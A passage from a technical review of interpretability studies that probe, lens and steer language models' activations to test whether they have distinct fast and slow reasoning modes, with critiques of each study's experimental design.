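The regression's result was almost inevitable. The benchmark and the mode label always coincide, so removing everything the benchmark predicts also removes everything the mode predicts.

If one of the numbers in the residual stream did track the reasoning mode, it might average 3 on deductive questions, 0 on inductive ones and −3 on abductive ones. The regression has the benchmark as an input, so it would predict 3 for LogiQA, 0 for ARC and −3 for αNLI. Subtracting these predictions would leave all three groups with an average of 0, and the same would happen to every other number in the vector. When groups of equal size have equal averages, a linear probe of this kind does best with all its weights at zero, which is equivalent to guessing. Accuracy would therefore have fallen to chance whether the groups had differed in reasoning, vocabulary or anything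 else.

Sahoo and colleagues partly acknowledge this, saying that including the benchmark in the correction may remove genuine signal along with the format. They suggest removing only the number of options and the response length. That would test the hypothesis that modes exist more fairly, but the probe could still recognise a science question by its vocabulary. No statistical correction can separate two labels that never differ in the data. Qwen3-14B could therefore still have modes, but the experiment shows that this design can't distinguish a reasoning mode from a question format.

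They offer two further pieces of evidence that the model reasons in one uniform way, and both are weak. In the first, they compared each written solution with descriptions of the three modes and assigned it to the most similar one. This matched the intended mode 42.5 percent of the time, which they call only slightly above the 33.3 percent expected by chance. But with several hundred solutions, the standard error is below 2 percentage points, so a gap of 9 points is unlikely to be chance. By the criterion they set themselves, agreement significantly above chance would mean that the model adapts its strategy. (The solutions might also resemble the descriptions for some other reason, such as shared vocabulary.)

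The other evidence comes from a steering experiment, in which researchers added the difference between two modes' average activations while the model retried questions it had got wrong. The model then solved 40.0 percent of them, against an average of 31.7 percent with random directions of the same strength. Of the 20 random directions, 5 did at least as well as the targeted one, which gives p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286. However, the experiment was so small that it could easily have missed a real effect. It used at most 15 questions, so the difference between 40.0 and 31.7 percent is little more than one question. With 20 random directions, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the targeted direction would have had to beat every random one to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

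The three modes also don't correspond to fast and slow thinking, since a person can deduce something or find an explanation either at a glance or after an hour's work. The study is relevant here because of its method. The same doubt applies to a direction that separates reasoning from memorisation if the reasoning and memory questions come from different benchmarks.

### A design that separates mode from format

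A better experiment would use the same questions in both modes, so that topic and numbers can't reveal the label. The model would get the bat-and-ball problem once with an instruction to answer immediately and once with an instruction to work through the steps. A probe could still score 100 percent by detecting the words "step by step" in the instruction, so the researcher should train it on some wordings and test it on others, including prompts that mention steps without asking for any.

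All versions of a question also have to be in the same set, either training or test. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, did this with physics problems in groups of four that differ in one irrelevant detail. In one group, the task is to find the kinetic energy of a moving object, and the prompt also gives the laboratory's floor area. Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly every time, but the probability it gave to the correct answer fell by a factor of 2.8 as the floor area rose from 10 to 80 square metres. They trained a probe to predict from the activations which problems would show such drops, and kept whole groups out of its training data.

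The probe's AUROC was 0.760, compared with 0.651 for a classifier given only the words of the prompt. But a classifier given the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities reached 0.727, which was not reliably worse than the probe. The probe may therefore have mostly detected uncertainty that was already visible in the output. A probe for deliberation also needs to be compared with a classifier based on this entropy.

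On 15 new sets, a version of the probe scored 0.820 overall but only 0.667 to 0.688 within each type of irrelevant detail. Some types affect the model more often than others, so the probe presumably raised its overall score by recognising the type, which is a smaller version of the problem with the three benchmarks.

Conflict items provide a test that a probe detecting only format would not be expected to pass. After training the probe on instructed answers, the researcher could apply it to prompts that don't mention how to answer. If conflict leads the model to deliberate, the probe's "slow" score should be higher on conflict items than on either their no-conflict twins or equally hard items without a lure. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the model may not deliberate on these items.

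Suitable items already exist for belief bias. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), a recent competition used 960 syllogisms, divided evenly among the four combinations of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable. Half are conflict items, meaning valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions or invalid arguments with believable ones. Validity and believability are each evenly split among both the conflict items and the rest, so neither property alone is enough to identify a conflict.

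A weighted sum of validity and believability cannot identify the arguments in which the two conflict. Suppose a probe adds a points if an argument is valid and c points if it is believable. The two conflict groups score a and c, and the two no-conflict groups score a + c and 0. Both pairs have the same total, so no threshold can separate the conflict groups from the no-conflict groups. The probe can classify at most three of the four groups correctly, which is 75 percent of the arguments if the groups are equal in size. If a linear probe detected conflict with higher accuracy than that, the activations would have to contain more than separate signals for validity and believability.

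Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, show that a probe's high score can be misleading unless the probe is also tested on the right cases. They had GPT-oss-20B grade solutions to maths problems, some of which reached the correct answer through flawed steps. They then trained a probe to detect whether the steps were valid, using only solutions that the model had graded correctly. The probe was about 89 percent accurate on new solutions of the same kind, but below 50 percent on flawed solutions that the model had wrongly accepted. In the training data, the model accepted a solution exactly when its steps were valid. When the model's verdict and the validity of the steps differed, the probe's output mostly matched the verdict.

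Sun and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a correct final answer distorts the model's representation of validity. Replacing the activations at the answer with those of a wrong answer flipped 56 percent of the model's verdicts on these solutions, which supports their interpretation. But the 89 percent figure alone doesn't show whether the probe detected validity or the model's upcoming verdict.

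The last part of the design is to test the classifier on a different task from the one it was trained on, for example by training it on syllogisms and testing it on bat-and-ball problems. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) shows why this is needed. It measures how much a model's hidden states change as the model works. On mostly computational problems, this measure rose when Qwen3-4B's thinking mode was on, but on difficult science questions it was highest with thinking off. A classifier that learned from the computational problems to treat a high value as a sign of thinking mode would therefore have got the science questions wrong.

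### Labels that don't match the mode

Even with matched questions, labels taken from a model's thinking switch may be wrong, because the model can still reason with thinking off. A probe trained on these labels would be comparing more reasoning with less. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition with thinking off, and 11,394 with it on. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found 113 tokens that signal reflection in the same model's "no-think" answers to another set of maths problems, while an older model without the switch produced none.

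Written steps don't guarantee Type 2 processing either. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that step-by-step answers to syllogisms often showed the same belief bias as direct answers. If Type 2 processing is what lets a reasoner set aside an automatic response, some of these chains of thought are wrongly labelled as Type 2.

### Probes of direct and step-by-step answers

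Recent probes of how models answer follow only part of this design. In *ThoughtProbe*, Wang and Xu (2025) gave three small models a set of school maths questions and sampled ten responses to each. They used GPT-4o to sort the responses into those with correct step-by-step reasoning and those that gave an answer directly. A linear probe at each model's best layer separated the two groups with a score above 80 percent. The questions and the prompt were the same for both labels, which rules out the main problem with the three benchmarks.

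The probe may still have detected the text that the model had already written, since activations differ when one response contains equations and the other only a number. Before the first token, all ten responses have the same activations because they start from the same prompt. They diverge only when the software picks different tokens. The labels also mix style with correctness, because a step-by-step response had to be correct to count. Using the probe to choose among possible continuations raised Mistral-7b's accuracy on the maths questions to 38 percent, from 34 percent with the best alternative method, but this improvement isn't evidence of a separate mode.

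Probes for reflection have a related weakness. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that hidden states just before a word such as "wait" were clearly separate from states that didn't lead to reflection. This may only reflect the upcoming word, since a state just before "wait" has to make "wait" a likely next token, and states before any other particular word would presumably be distinctive too. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) splits its data more carefully, keeping all responses to a question in the same set. Its probes detected several reasoning behaviours in Qwen3-4B, but they read layer 35 of 36, where the model has almost finished computing its next-token prediction.

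Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) report the most thorough test on new tasks in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They asked two models the same questions twice, once with instructions to reason step by step and once with instructions to answer directly. Then they copied hidden states, one at a time, from the chain of thought into the last position of the direct prompt. They labelled a state "recovering" if the model now answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. On unseen questions from 25 tasks, a probe trained to predict this label had an average AUROC of 0.84 in LLaMA 3.1 8B. On tasks it hadn't been trained on, it averaged 0.71 if they involved the same type of reasoning and 0.65 if they didn't. Transfer between arithmetic and other types of reasoning was weaker.

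So the recovering states have something in common across tasks, though not much. Both labels come from the same chain of thought, so the shared element isn't a slow mode as opposed to a fast one. The copying also took place at layer 29 of 32, which leaves few layers for further computation, so some recovering states may simply have been about to produce the answer.

Mehrafarin and Konstas also used the labelled states to build a direction for each question. Turning the direct prompt's last state towards that direction raised LLaMA's average accuracy from 46 to 85 percent. These directions came from states already known to produce the correct answer, so they may have carried the answer itself. When the researchers averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46 percent. Averaging should weaken the answers to particular questions more than it weakens a general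 mode of careful reasoning.

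## Reading how an answer forms from layer to layer

Researchers can see which answer is ahead partway through a forward pass by taking the step that turns a model's final activations into a word and applying it earlier, for example after layer 10 or layer 20. Unlike probing, this method needs no labelled examples. On a conflict item, researchers can use it to check whether the lure leads at first and the correct answer later overtakes it.

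### The logit lens

At the end of a forward pass, a model normalises the vector at the last position, which mostly means rescaling it. It then multiplies the vector by a matrix W that has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist described on LessWrong in 2020, does the same to the vector h after an earlier layer l:

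p = softmax(norm(hₗ) · W)

Because layers only add to the residual stream, a vector from halfway through may already resemble the final one.

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Illinois is". The answer is Springfield, and the lure is Chicago, the largest city in the state. In a 40-layer model, a lure that leads early and loses late might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Layer | Probability of Chicago | Probability of Springfield | Log difference |
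|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | −0.7 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.002 | −3.0 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.33 | +0.5 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.74 | +2.0 |

The last column is the natural logarithm of Springfield's probability divided by Chicago's, so it is negative while the lure leads.

At layer 10, Chicago is twice as probable as Springfield, but both are so improbable that the top word is almost certainly something else. A lead for one of two chosen words doesn't mean the model has begun to form an answer.

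An early layer may also hold information in a form that the output step can't decode. A variant called the *tuned lens* therefore trains a linear map for each layer, which adjusts the layer's vectors so that the decoded prediction is as close as possible to the model's final one. But like a probe, the map may detect information that predicts the final answer and that the model has not yet used.

### Interference from a competing answer

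Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, used the logit lens to look for this pattern in 20 open models and six domains. Eighteen were language models with 124 million to 405 billion parameters, and the other two recognise objects in pictures. One domain was object recognition, and two others used the same capital cities, once with the question alone and once with both cities as options. In the language tasks, they compared items that have a tempting wrong answer with items that don't.

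| Task | With a competing answer | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Illinois: Springfield or Chicago | France: Paris or Marseille |
| Animals | Whale: mammal or fish | Salmon: fish or mammal |
| Gender | A carpenter who is somebody's grandmother: woman or man | A carpenter who is somebody's grandfather: man or woman |
| Syllogisms | Logic and belief disagree | The remaining arguments |

They defined two measures, "change of mind" and "time to decision". Change of mind is the lure's largest lead over the correct answer at any layer, minus any lead it still has at the last layer. In the Illinois example, the score would be 3.0 if the correct answer won in the end. If the model's preference for Chicago only shrank from 3.0 to 1.0, the score would be 2.0, even though the model never changed its answer. Time to decision is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead.

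Both measures were generally higher on items with a competing answer. Three models show the range of results on the capitals. OLMo-2 13B favoured the lure in its middle layers and the correct answer later, as in the invented example. GPT-2, the smallest model, favoured the lure throughout, and Llama-3.1 405B, the largest, favoured the correct answer throughout. If early layers are Type 1 and late layers are Type 2, Llama should also have favoured the lure in its early layers.

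The change-of-mind effect did not appear in the gender items or the syllogisms. Its absence from the gender items is a serious failure because they are the most closely matched. Their two versions differ only in a word such as "grandmother" or "grandfather", while the capitals items compare Illinois with France. Paris is both the capital and the best-known city in France, so a model that starts with the most familiar name will start with the correct answer there but the wrong one for Illinois. The early lead could therefore reflect how often each name appears in text, without any conflict between two ways of answering.

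Mid-sized models also tended to have the highest change-of-mind scores whether or not an item had a competing answer, so something other than the competing answer must account for part of their scores. Time to decision is easier to explain without two systems, since a single process that gathers evidence would also settle later on harder items.

### Predicting how people respond

Hu and Lepori also tested whether the layers help to predict people's behaviour. Fifty-six people typed the capitals while software logged every keystroke, including backspaces, as when someone starts to type "Chicago" and deletes it. Another 41 chose between two cities. In data from an older experiment, 108 people moved a cursor to the correct category for an animal, and the path could bend towards "fish" before reaching "mammal". Hu and Lepori also used people's accuracy and response times on the syllogisms and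 the pictures.

A model's final output might predict all this by itself, so Hu and colleagues began with a regression on four properties of that output: its entropy, the rank and log probability of the correct answer, and the log difference between the two answers. They then added measures of change across the layers, one at a time, and computed a *Bayes factor* for each. A Bayes factor of 3 means that the data are three times as probable under the regression with the new measure as under the one without it.

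Many of the added measures, including both measures of interference, improved the prediction, and many still improved it when the baseline regression used a middle layer instead of the last one. The size of the gain depended on the model, the task and the human measure, and many of the added measures explained almost none of the variation in people's responses. Larger models explained more of the variation on syllogisms and on choosing between two cities, but less on animals.

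So the path to an answer contains information about human difficulty that the final output lacks. This is weaker than evidence for two processes, because general measures, such as entropy summed over all layers, also improved predictions. That would also happen if some items were simply hard for both people and models. The human data on capitals cover only the 42 items with a competing answer, so they can show which of those items people found harder, but not whether people and models react alike to a competing answer.

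### Fast and slow measures of reading

Research on reading provides a finer comparison with time. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) applied both lenses to models from three families to compute each word's *surprisal*, −log p(word | preceding words), at each layer. People tend to take longer over surprising words. The researchers measured how much each layer's surprisal improved predictions of human reading data that already accounted for word length and frequency.

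Some of the human measures are fast. In self-paced reading, people press a button to see the next word. First-pass gaze duration is the time the eyes spend on a word before moving on, typically about 200 milliseconds. Other measures are slower. The N400 is a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. In the Maze task, people choose which of two words can continue the sentence.

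One collection of stories has data from both self-paced reading and the Maze task. The table gives the average improvement in fit from the logit lens (in log-likelihood, multiplied by 1,000).

| Part of the model | Self-paced reading | Maze task |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of the layers | 23.6 | 1.6 |
| Second fifth | 23.8 | 4.3 |
| Third fifth | 21.2 | 8.2 |
| Fourth fifth | 13.4 | 18.2 |
| Last fifth | 7.1 | 31.8 |

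For the same text, the early layers predicted self-paced reading best and the last layers predicted the Maze task best. The general pattern held across the four main measures, including when the researchers looked only at the last words of clauses and sentences, where people often pause.

With one set of sentences, however, later layers fitted even gaze durations best. The pattern also did not extend to some other measures, such as the time people spend looking at a word again, and in other languages the best layers tended to be later. The choice of lens can also change which layers fit best. For the N400 in one dataset, the best fit was in the first fifth of the layers with the logit lens (57.5, against 32.3 in the last fifth), but in the last fifth with the tuned lens (37.1, against 11.3 in the first). A claim about what happens early in a model should therefore hold under both lenses.

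The difference in speed between these measures doesn't make them Type 1 and Type 2, since a brain response 400 milliseconds after a word is no more deliberate than a glance at it. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that the measures differ in their use of context. From earlier to later layers, surprisal gradually shifted from resembling that of a bigram model, which predicts each word from only the word before it, toward that of a large model that uses the whole passage. The Maze task seems to require more context and more working memory than ordinary reading. This gives it some connection with Type 2 processing, but a single process would also produce a gradual increase in the use of context.

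### The same steps with more error

The best case for a single process comes from an experiment whose results surprised the researchers. Prystawski and Goodman (2025), in *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, showed people a row of five connected lights. Each pair of neighbouring lights was either always the same or always opposite. People learned these rules from neighbouring pairs, then had to work out whether any one light was on or off from the state of any other. Half of the 162 participants had five seconds for each answer.

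If people under time pressure give up reasoning, they should still do well on neighbouring lights, which they have learned, and drop to chance on distant ones. This was the researchers' prediction. The alternative is that people go through the same steps in a hurry and make more mistakes at each. If the chance of an error at each step is p, and the lights are n steps apart, two errors cancel out, because reversing on and off twice leads back to the right answer. The probability of answering correctly is therefore the probability of an even number of errors:

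P(correct) = (1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ) / 2

With p = 0.1, accuracy falls from 90 percent at one step to 82, 76 and 70 percent at two, three and four. With p = 0.25, it falls from 75 percent to about 63, 56 and 53 percent over the same steps.

Accuracy declined with distance in both groups, and the time limit also lowered accuracy on neighbouring lights. The odds of a correct answer were 7.8 times as high without the limit as with it for neighbouring lights, and about 4.2 times as high for the rest (7.84 × 0.53, the reported interaction). The limit had been predicted to have a larger effect on distant lights.

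Prystawski and Goodman then reproduced the pattern with small eight-layer transformers trained from scratch on neighbouring lights. They made each model work through every light on the path but read its predictions from an earlier layer, so that each step involved less computation. Results from layer 4 resembled those of the hurried group, and results from layer 6 resembled those of the group without a time limit. A single process that stops earlier at each step can therefore produce the effects of time pressure.

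The models took every step because the procedure forced them to, so their results aren't evidence that people did. A switch between two modes could also fit the human data. If hurried people reasoned as well as the p = 0.1 group on half of the questions and guessed on the others, their accuracy would be 70, 66, 63 and 60 percent, which also declines gently from a lower starting point. The experiment counted a missed deadline as a wrong answer, which would lower the scores in much the same way. Prystawski and Goodman themselves say that careful reasoning cut short by the deadline might explain the results.

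The task also has no lure, because each light is on half the time and so no quick answer feels right. The study gives a good reason to doubt that time pressure switches reasoning off, but it doesn't explain why, on other tasks, hurried people choose the believable conclusion more often instead of making errors of every kind. The one-process account can explain this only if there is a reason for the lure to be ahead when the process stops.

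### Knowledge below and reasoning above

A more direct claim about depth is that a model retrieves knowledge in its lower layers and reasons in its higher ones. Yang, Gao and Wu (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, gave 15 models multiple-choice questions under two prompts. The fast prompt asked for an answer straight away, and the slow one asked for a first answer and then a chain of thought to adjust it. They took accuracy under the fast prompt as the measure of knowledge, and the gain from the slow prompt as the measure of reasoning:

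reasoning gain = slow accuracy − fast accuracy

The gain is the share of answers that the chain of thought corrects minus the share that it spoils. On MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, Qwen 1.5B corrected 13.8 percent of its answers but spoiled 17.7 percent, so its accuracy fell by 3.9 points. Averaged over the models, the slow prompt raised accuracy by 19.0 points in mathematics and lowered it by 3.0 in political science. These results help show when a chain of thought is worthwhile. However, the definition counts everything a model does without writing steps as knowledge, so it would treat a product correctly calculated in one forward pass as remembered.

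The claim about depth rests on another measurement, which the study reports for two models, Qwen 7B and LLaMA 8B. For each layer, the researchers compared activations under the two prompts using *centered kernel alignment*, a score of how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs. The score is 1 when the arrangements match. It stayed high in the lower layers and fell in the higher ones. They concluded that retrieving knowledge in the lower layers is common to both prompts and that the slow prompt adds reasoning in the higher ones.

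The fall in similarity shows only that the higher layers, which are closer to the output, differ more between the prompts. One prompt asks for just an answer and the other also asks for an explanation, so the model has to prepare different words. A simple control would compare two fast prompts, one asking for the letter of the answer and the other for its full text. If their similarity also fell in the higher layers, the fall would not be a sign of reasoning.

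The capitals are also hard to fit into this division. Springfield is as much stored knowledge as Chicago, yet OLMo-2 13B came to favour the correct capitals only in its later layers. Later layers can evidently help choose between two stored names, whether or not that counts as reasoning.

### Movement in the activations

The logit lens reduces a vector to the words it favours. The measure of hidden-state change from the May 2026 paper *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, called StALT, uses the whole vector instead. If h(t, l) is the vector at token t and layer l, then

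StALT = average over t of Σₗ w(t, l) × ‖h(t, l) − h(t−1, l)‖

The weights w at each token add up to 1 and are largest for the layers that change the vector most. In practice, almost all the weight falls on a single layer. When the weighting was made as sharp as possible, so that only the layer with the largest change counted, the score predicted correct answers on a maths test exactly as well as before in four of the five reasoning models.

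Some results suggest that StALT tracks how much a model has to work out for itself. In Qwen3-4B, StALT rose on maths problems when thinking mode was on. It fell as the prompt supplied more of a worked solution, for both correct and incorrect answers. It also fell steadily when the researchers trained the model on solutions to the same problems, although accuracy rose slightly.

The exception mentioned earlier, where StALT was largest with thinking off, came from a set of science questions called GPQA-Diamond. Switching thinking on raised accuracy there and nearly tripled the length of the answers, but StALT fell to the level of the base model, which had no training for reasoning. The paper attributes this to the many tokens in a long chain that recall facts or compare options, which lower the average. With thinking off, the model may fit its reasoning into fewer tokens, each with a larger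 change. This is plausible, but it explains the result after the fact, and the experiments don't isolate a single cause of the movement.

If the explanation is right, this is another sign that the thinking switch doesn't reliably show where reasoning takes place. If it is wrong, large movements aren't specific to reasoning. Either way, a high value alone can't identify Type 2 processing.

### An overridden intuition or an unfinished computation

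When someone writes 10 cents, crosses it out and writes 5, the first answer was complete enough to put on paper. In a forward pass, the model produces no output until the last layer. "Chicago" at layer 20 is an answer only in the sense that a researcher applied the output step there, and the model never learned to answer from that layer.

The arithmetic of the lens makes the problem clearer. In the difference between two log probabilities, the denominator of the softmax cancels, which leaves

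log p(Springfield) − log p(Chicago) = norm(h) · (w_Springfield − w_Chicago)

where the last two vectors are the words' columns in W. Since h is a sum of the layers' outputs, the difference is a running total, apart from the rescaling. In the Illinois example, the total is −3 after 20 layers and +2 at the end, so the later layers contribute +5. A single process would give the same curve if the association between Illinois and its best-known city took effect before the word "capital" did. This would also supply the reason the one-process account needs for a lure to be ahead when time runs out.

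The present evidence fits a computation that is unfinished in the early layers better than one whose first answer is later overridden. Early layers resemble a model that ignores most of the context, and the change-of-mind effect does not appear in the most closely matched items. The early lead could still come from what might be called intuition, since quickly associating a state with a famous city is typical of Type 1 processing, but a later correction within the same pass is just as automatic.

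The later layers would count as overriding the lure only if they responded to it. A researcher could remove Chicago's lead at layer 20 and see how much the remaining layers add in favour of Springfield. If they still add about 5, they were promoting Springfield regardless of the lure. If they add much less, the lure was probably part of what caused the correction.

An easier test, which requires no intervention, compares the question about Illinois's capital with a better-matched prompt, such as "The largest city of Illinois is". If Chicago's early lead is the same under both prompts, the model has not yet used the difference between a capital and a largest city. If the activations already reflect that difference and Chicago still leads under the capital prompt, Chicago is competing with the right answer in the way dual process theorists describe.

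## Steering models towards fast or slow thinking

Unlike probes and lenses, steering can show whether a direction in activation space affects what the model does. Several groups have published vectors that make a model think faster or slower, reason instead of remember, or judge an argument by its logic instead of its content. It is harder to show that the vectors' names accurately describe their effects.

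### How to build a steering vector

The usual method needs two sets of inputs, A and B, that differ in the property of interest. You run the model on both, save the residual stream h at one layer and position, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (average h over A) − (average h over B)

To steer the model towards A, you add a multiple of this vector during the forward pass:

h ← h + αv

A negative α steers towards B. To remove the direction altogether, you project it out, using the vector v̂ = v / ‖v‖, which has length 1:

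h ← h − (v̂ · h) v̂

As an example, suppose each activation has only two numbers. If activations average (4, 1) for fast answers and (1, 5) for slow answers, then v = (3, −4), which has length 5, and v̂ = (0.6, −0.8). Adding half of v to the activation h = (2, 1) gives (3.5, −1). To project v out of h instead, you compute v̂ · h = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 and subtract 0.4 × v̂, which leaves (1.76, 1.32). Adding v moves every activation by the same amount, while projecting it out moves each one by however much is needed to make its component along v zero.

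If the inputs come in pairs, such as a fast and a slow answer to the same question, you can instead subtract one internal state from the other in each pair and find the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. Principal component analysis first subtracts the average, which would remove what the differences have in common. Researchers therefore reverse the sign of half the differences, so that the average is near zero and the shared direction accounts for most of the variation.

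Either way, the vector captures every difference between the two sets, not only the behaviour of interest. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) partly addresses this problem by projecting the content of the question out of the activations before averaging them. This projection can't remove a difference in style that always accompanies the behaviour.

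### A vector for thinking speed

In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) first looked at how DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to write long chains of thought, begins those chains. On a maths benchmark, its 100 shortest chains usually began with "To" or "First", and its 100 longest with "Okay" or "Alright". When the researchers forced the first word to be "To", this shortened the chains by a factor of 5.4 on average, and the model kept 60 percent of its accuracy.

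They used this switch to collect a fast and a slow answer to each of about 7,500 maths problems, and kept the pairs in which both answers were correct. They took the first two steps of each fast answer and cut the slow answer to about the same length, then computed the principal component of the paired differences at the last token. This design is much better than comparing different benchmarks, because the paired excerpts match in question and length, so neither topic nor position in the text can explain the resulting vector.

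They added the vector at every token, mostly in the last third of the layers. A positive α speeds the model up and a negative one slows it down. The table gives average changes across four maths, science and programming benchmarks for two 32-billion-parameter models. For comparison, the last row gives the results of appending "Wait" to the finished reasoning three times to make the model check its answer.

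| Intervention | DeepSeek distilled model: accuracy (points) | DeepSeek distilled model: tokens | QwQ: accuracy (points) | QwQ: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = −4 (slower) | +2.0 | +2,104 | +1.1 | +858 |
| α = 4 (faster) | −3.3 | −1,681 | −0.2 | −878 |
| α = 16 (much faster) | −24.9 | −5,319 | −3.4 | −1,962 |
| "Wait" three times | −0.7 | +8,052 | −0.3 | +2,190 |

The vector came only from maths problems but also changed the length of answers about science and code. Steering also does more than lengthen answers, because the "Wait" method added far more tokens and slightly lowered accuracy. When used to speed up thinking, steering beat cutting the chain off at a matching length by 8 to 11 points on average. That is a weak baseline, since a chain cut off midway often hasn't reached an answer. A prompt asking for brief reasoning would be a fairer one.

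Lin and colleagues call the two ends of their vector System 1 and System 2, but their fast answers are chains of thought too. In their example, the fast answer gives a plan to factor a quadratic and then works out the two numbers needed, while the slow one includes a "Hmm" and a reminder of what a prime number is. Neither is an automatic response that the model would have to set aside. In Evans and Stanovich's terms, the vector seems to change the mode of Type 2 processing from terse to careful.

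They also built a controller that adjusts the speed during an answer. At each token, it measures how far the predictions of earlier layers, read with the logit lens, differ from the final prediction. When the difference jumps above its recent average, the controller slows the model by setting α to −4. Otherwise, it lets the model speed up. This raised accuracy by 1.3 points on average and used 8.6 percent fewer tokens. In a control experiment on the 7B model, a coin flip chose between the fastest and slowest settings at each token. Accuracy was 0.3 to 1.3 points lower than with the controller, and the model used 24 to 34 percent more tokens, so measuring the difference between layers helped mainly with efficiency.

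This arrangement resembles a monitor that detects difficulty and triggers more thought, but a program outside the model reads the signal and acts on it. The experiment shows that the activations contain information useful for deciding when to slow down, but it doesn't show whether the model itself uses that information.

A steering vector can change the length of a model's reasoning and little else. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) steers activations towards or away from the region they occupy as reasoning ends. At low strengths, the chains of thought became longer or shorter while accuracy changed by only about 1 percent. At high strengths, the model fell into loops, and the extra text no longer reflected useful computation. It would therefore be wrong to label this vector "deliberation" because it produces longer chains.

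### Reasoning and memorisation on one axis

The fourth of the five claims is that a direction marks each type of processing. The best-known candidate comes from Hong, Zhou and colleagues' *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025). They computed it by subtracting the average activations on questions that mostly need memory from the average on questions that mostly need reasoning, both taken at the last token of the prompt. They assigned some benchmarks entirely to one side, such as school maths to reasoning. For MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, GPT-4o scored each question from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning), and they split the test at 0.5.

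A question's position along the direction correlated closely with GPT-4o's score, with a rank correlation of 0.84 in LLaMA3-8B. The same direction separated the two groups in English and Chinese and in several formats. Programming tasks, which need both memory and reasoning, fell near the boundary between them.

They then tuned the steering strength on separate validation questions and steered four models towards reasoning on the reasoning questions and towards memory on the memory questions. Gemma2-9B improved from 29.2 to 44.7 percent on the reasoning half of MMLU-Pro, and from 37.5 to 50.1 percent on the memory half. Most other gains were much smaller, such as 0.8 to 4.1 points on the school maths benchmark GSM8K. Steering with random vectors, tuned just as carefully, would show how much of the improvement is specific to the direction.

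Hong and colleagues also collected 184 questions that lay on the wrong side of the boundary and that LLaMA3-8B had answered incorrectly. Steering them to the side that matched GPT-4o's score raised accuracy from 0 to 21 percent. This result is weaker than it sounds because a set made up entirely of errors can't get worse, so any disturbance that changes some answers will raise its score. Guessing alone would get about a tenth of the questions right, since MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options.

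One of these questions also shows how poorly the axis fits dual process theory. The model is told that a sound wave of frequency f travels through air at speed v, and has to give the speed of a wave of frequency 4f. The answer is v, because the speed doesn't depend on frequency. Without steering, the model answered v/4, which a psychologist would probably call the lure, since the 4 in the question prompts a quick calculation. Steering towards the "memory" end of the axis led the model to the right answer.

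The best evidence for the axis uses GSM-Symbolic, which fills each of 100 templates from GSM8K with 50 sets of new numbers and details. Steering towards reasoning raised accuracy on both benchmarks. Steering towards memory hurt GSM-Symbolic more than GSM8K, as expected if the models had memorised some of the original problems. It also raised accuracy on the memory half of MMLU-Pro. However, a single process with an adjustable weight on stored answers would produce the same trade-off.

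Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, asked whether the direction survives further training, since some developers use it as a fixed reference point while they train a model. He used the small model Qwen3-0.6B and a public version of it trained on maths with GRPO, a method that rewards a model for answers that beat the average of its own attempts. Half of his 400 prompts were maths problems and half were factual questions of similar length.

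Before the extra training, one direction classified 99.75 percent of the prompts correctly, matching a probe that used all 1,024 dimensions. But a classifier that only counted words reached 96 percent, so the direction may mostly separate maths vocabulary from trivia vocabulary. Sahoo and colleagues raised the same doubt about modes of reasoning.

After the training, a direction still separated the prompts almost perfectly, but it had moved. The cosine between the old and new directions, where 1 means identical and 0 perpendicular, averaged 0.45 over the layers and fell to 0.17 at its lowest. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in size, so the old and new directions still overlapped much more than chance would predict. Adding the old vector to the trained model would push the activations, on average, about 45 percent as far along the new direction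 as a vector of the same length pointing that way. Nabi did not test whether the old vector still steers the model, and his result concerns one small model.

Other researchers label internal features in a similar way. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) counts how often each feature is active on tasks it calls System 1, such as a test of common misconceptions, and on System 2 tasks, such as school maths. It gives each feature the score

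D = (count on System 2 tasks − count on System 1 tasks) / (total count)

and calls the third with the highest scores "System 2" and the third with the lowest "System 1". The method would label a third of the features "System 2" even if all of them had nearly the same score.

### Vectors for backtracking and uncertainty

Slow thinking may be several habits that usually occur together. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote almost twice as many sentences as ordinary models (27.6 against 14.4). They also used a larger share of those sentences to express uncertainty, test examples and *backtrack*, which means to abandon one approach for another.

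To find a vector for each habit, they had three such models solve 500 problems and asked GPT-4o to mark where each habit occurred. They averaged the activations over the marked passages, including the token just before each passage, where the model turns to the new behaviour. From this they subtracted the average over the whole dataset. To choose a layer, they estimated how much adding the vector u would change the next-token prediction:

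change ≈ u · (gradient of the change in prediction with respect to h)

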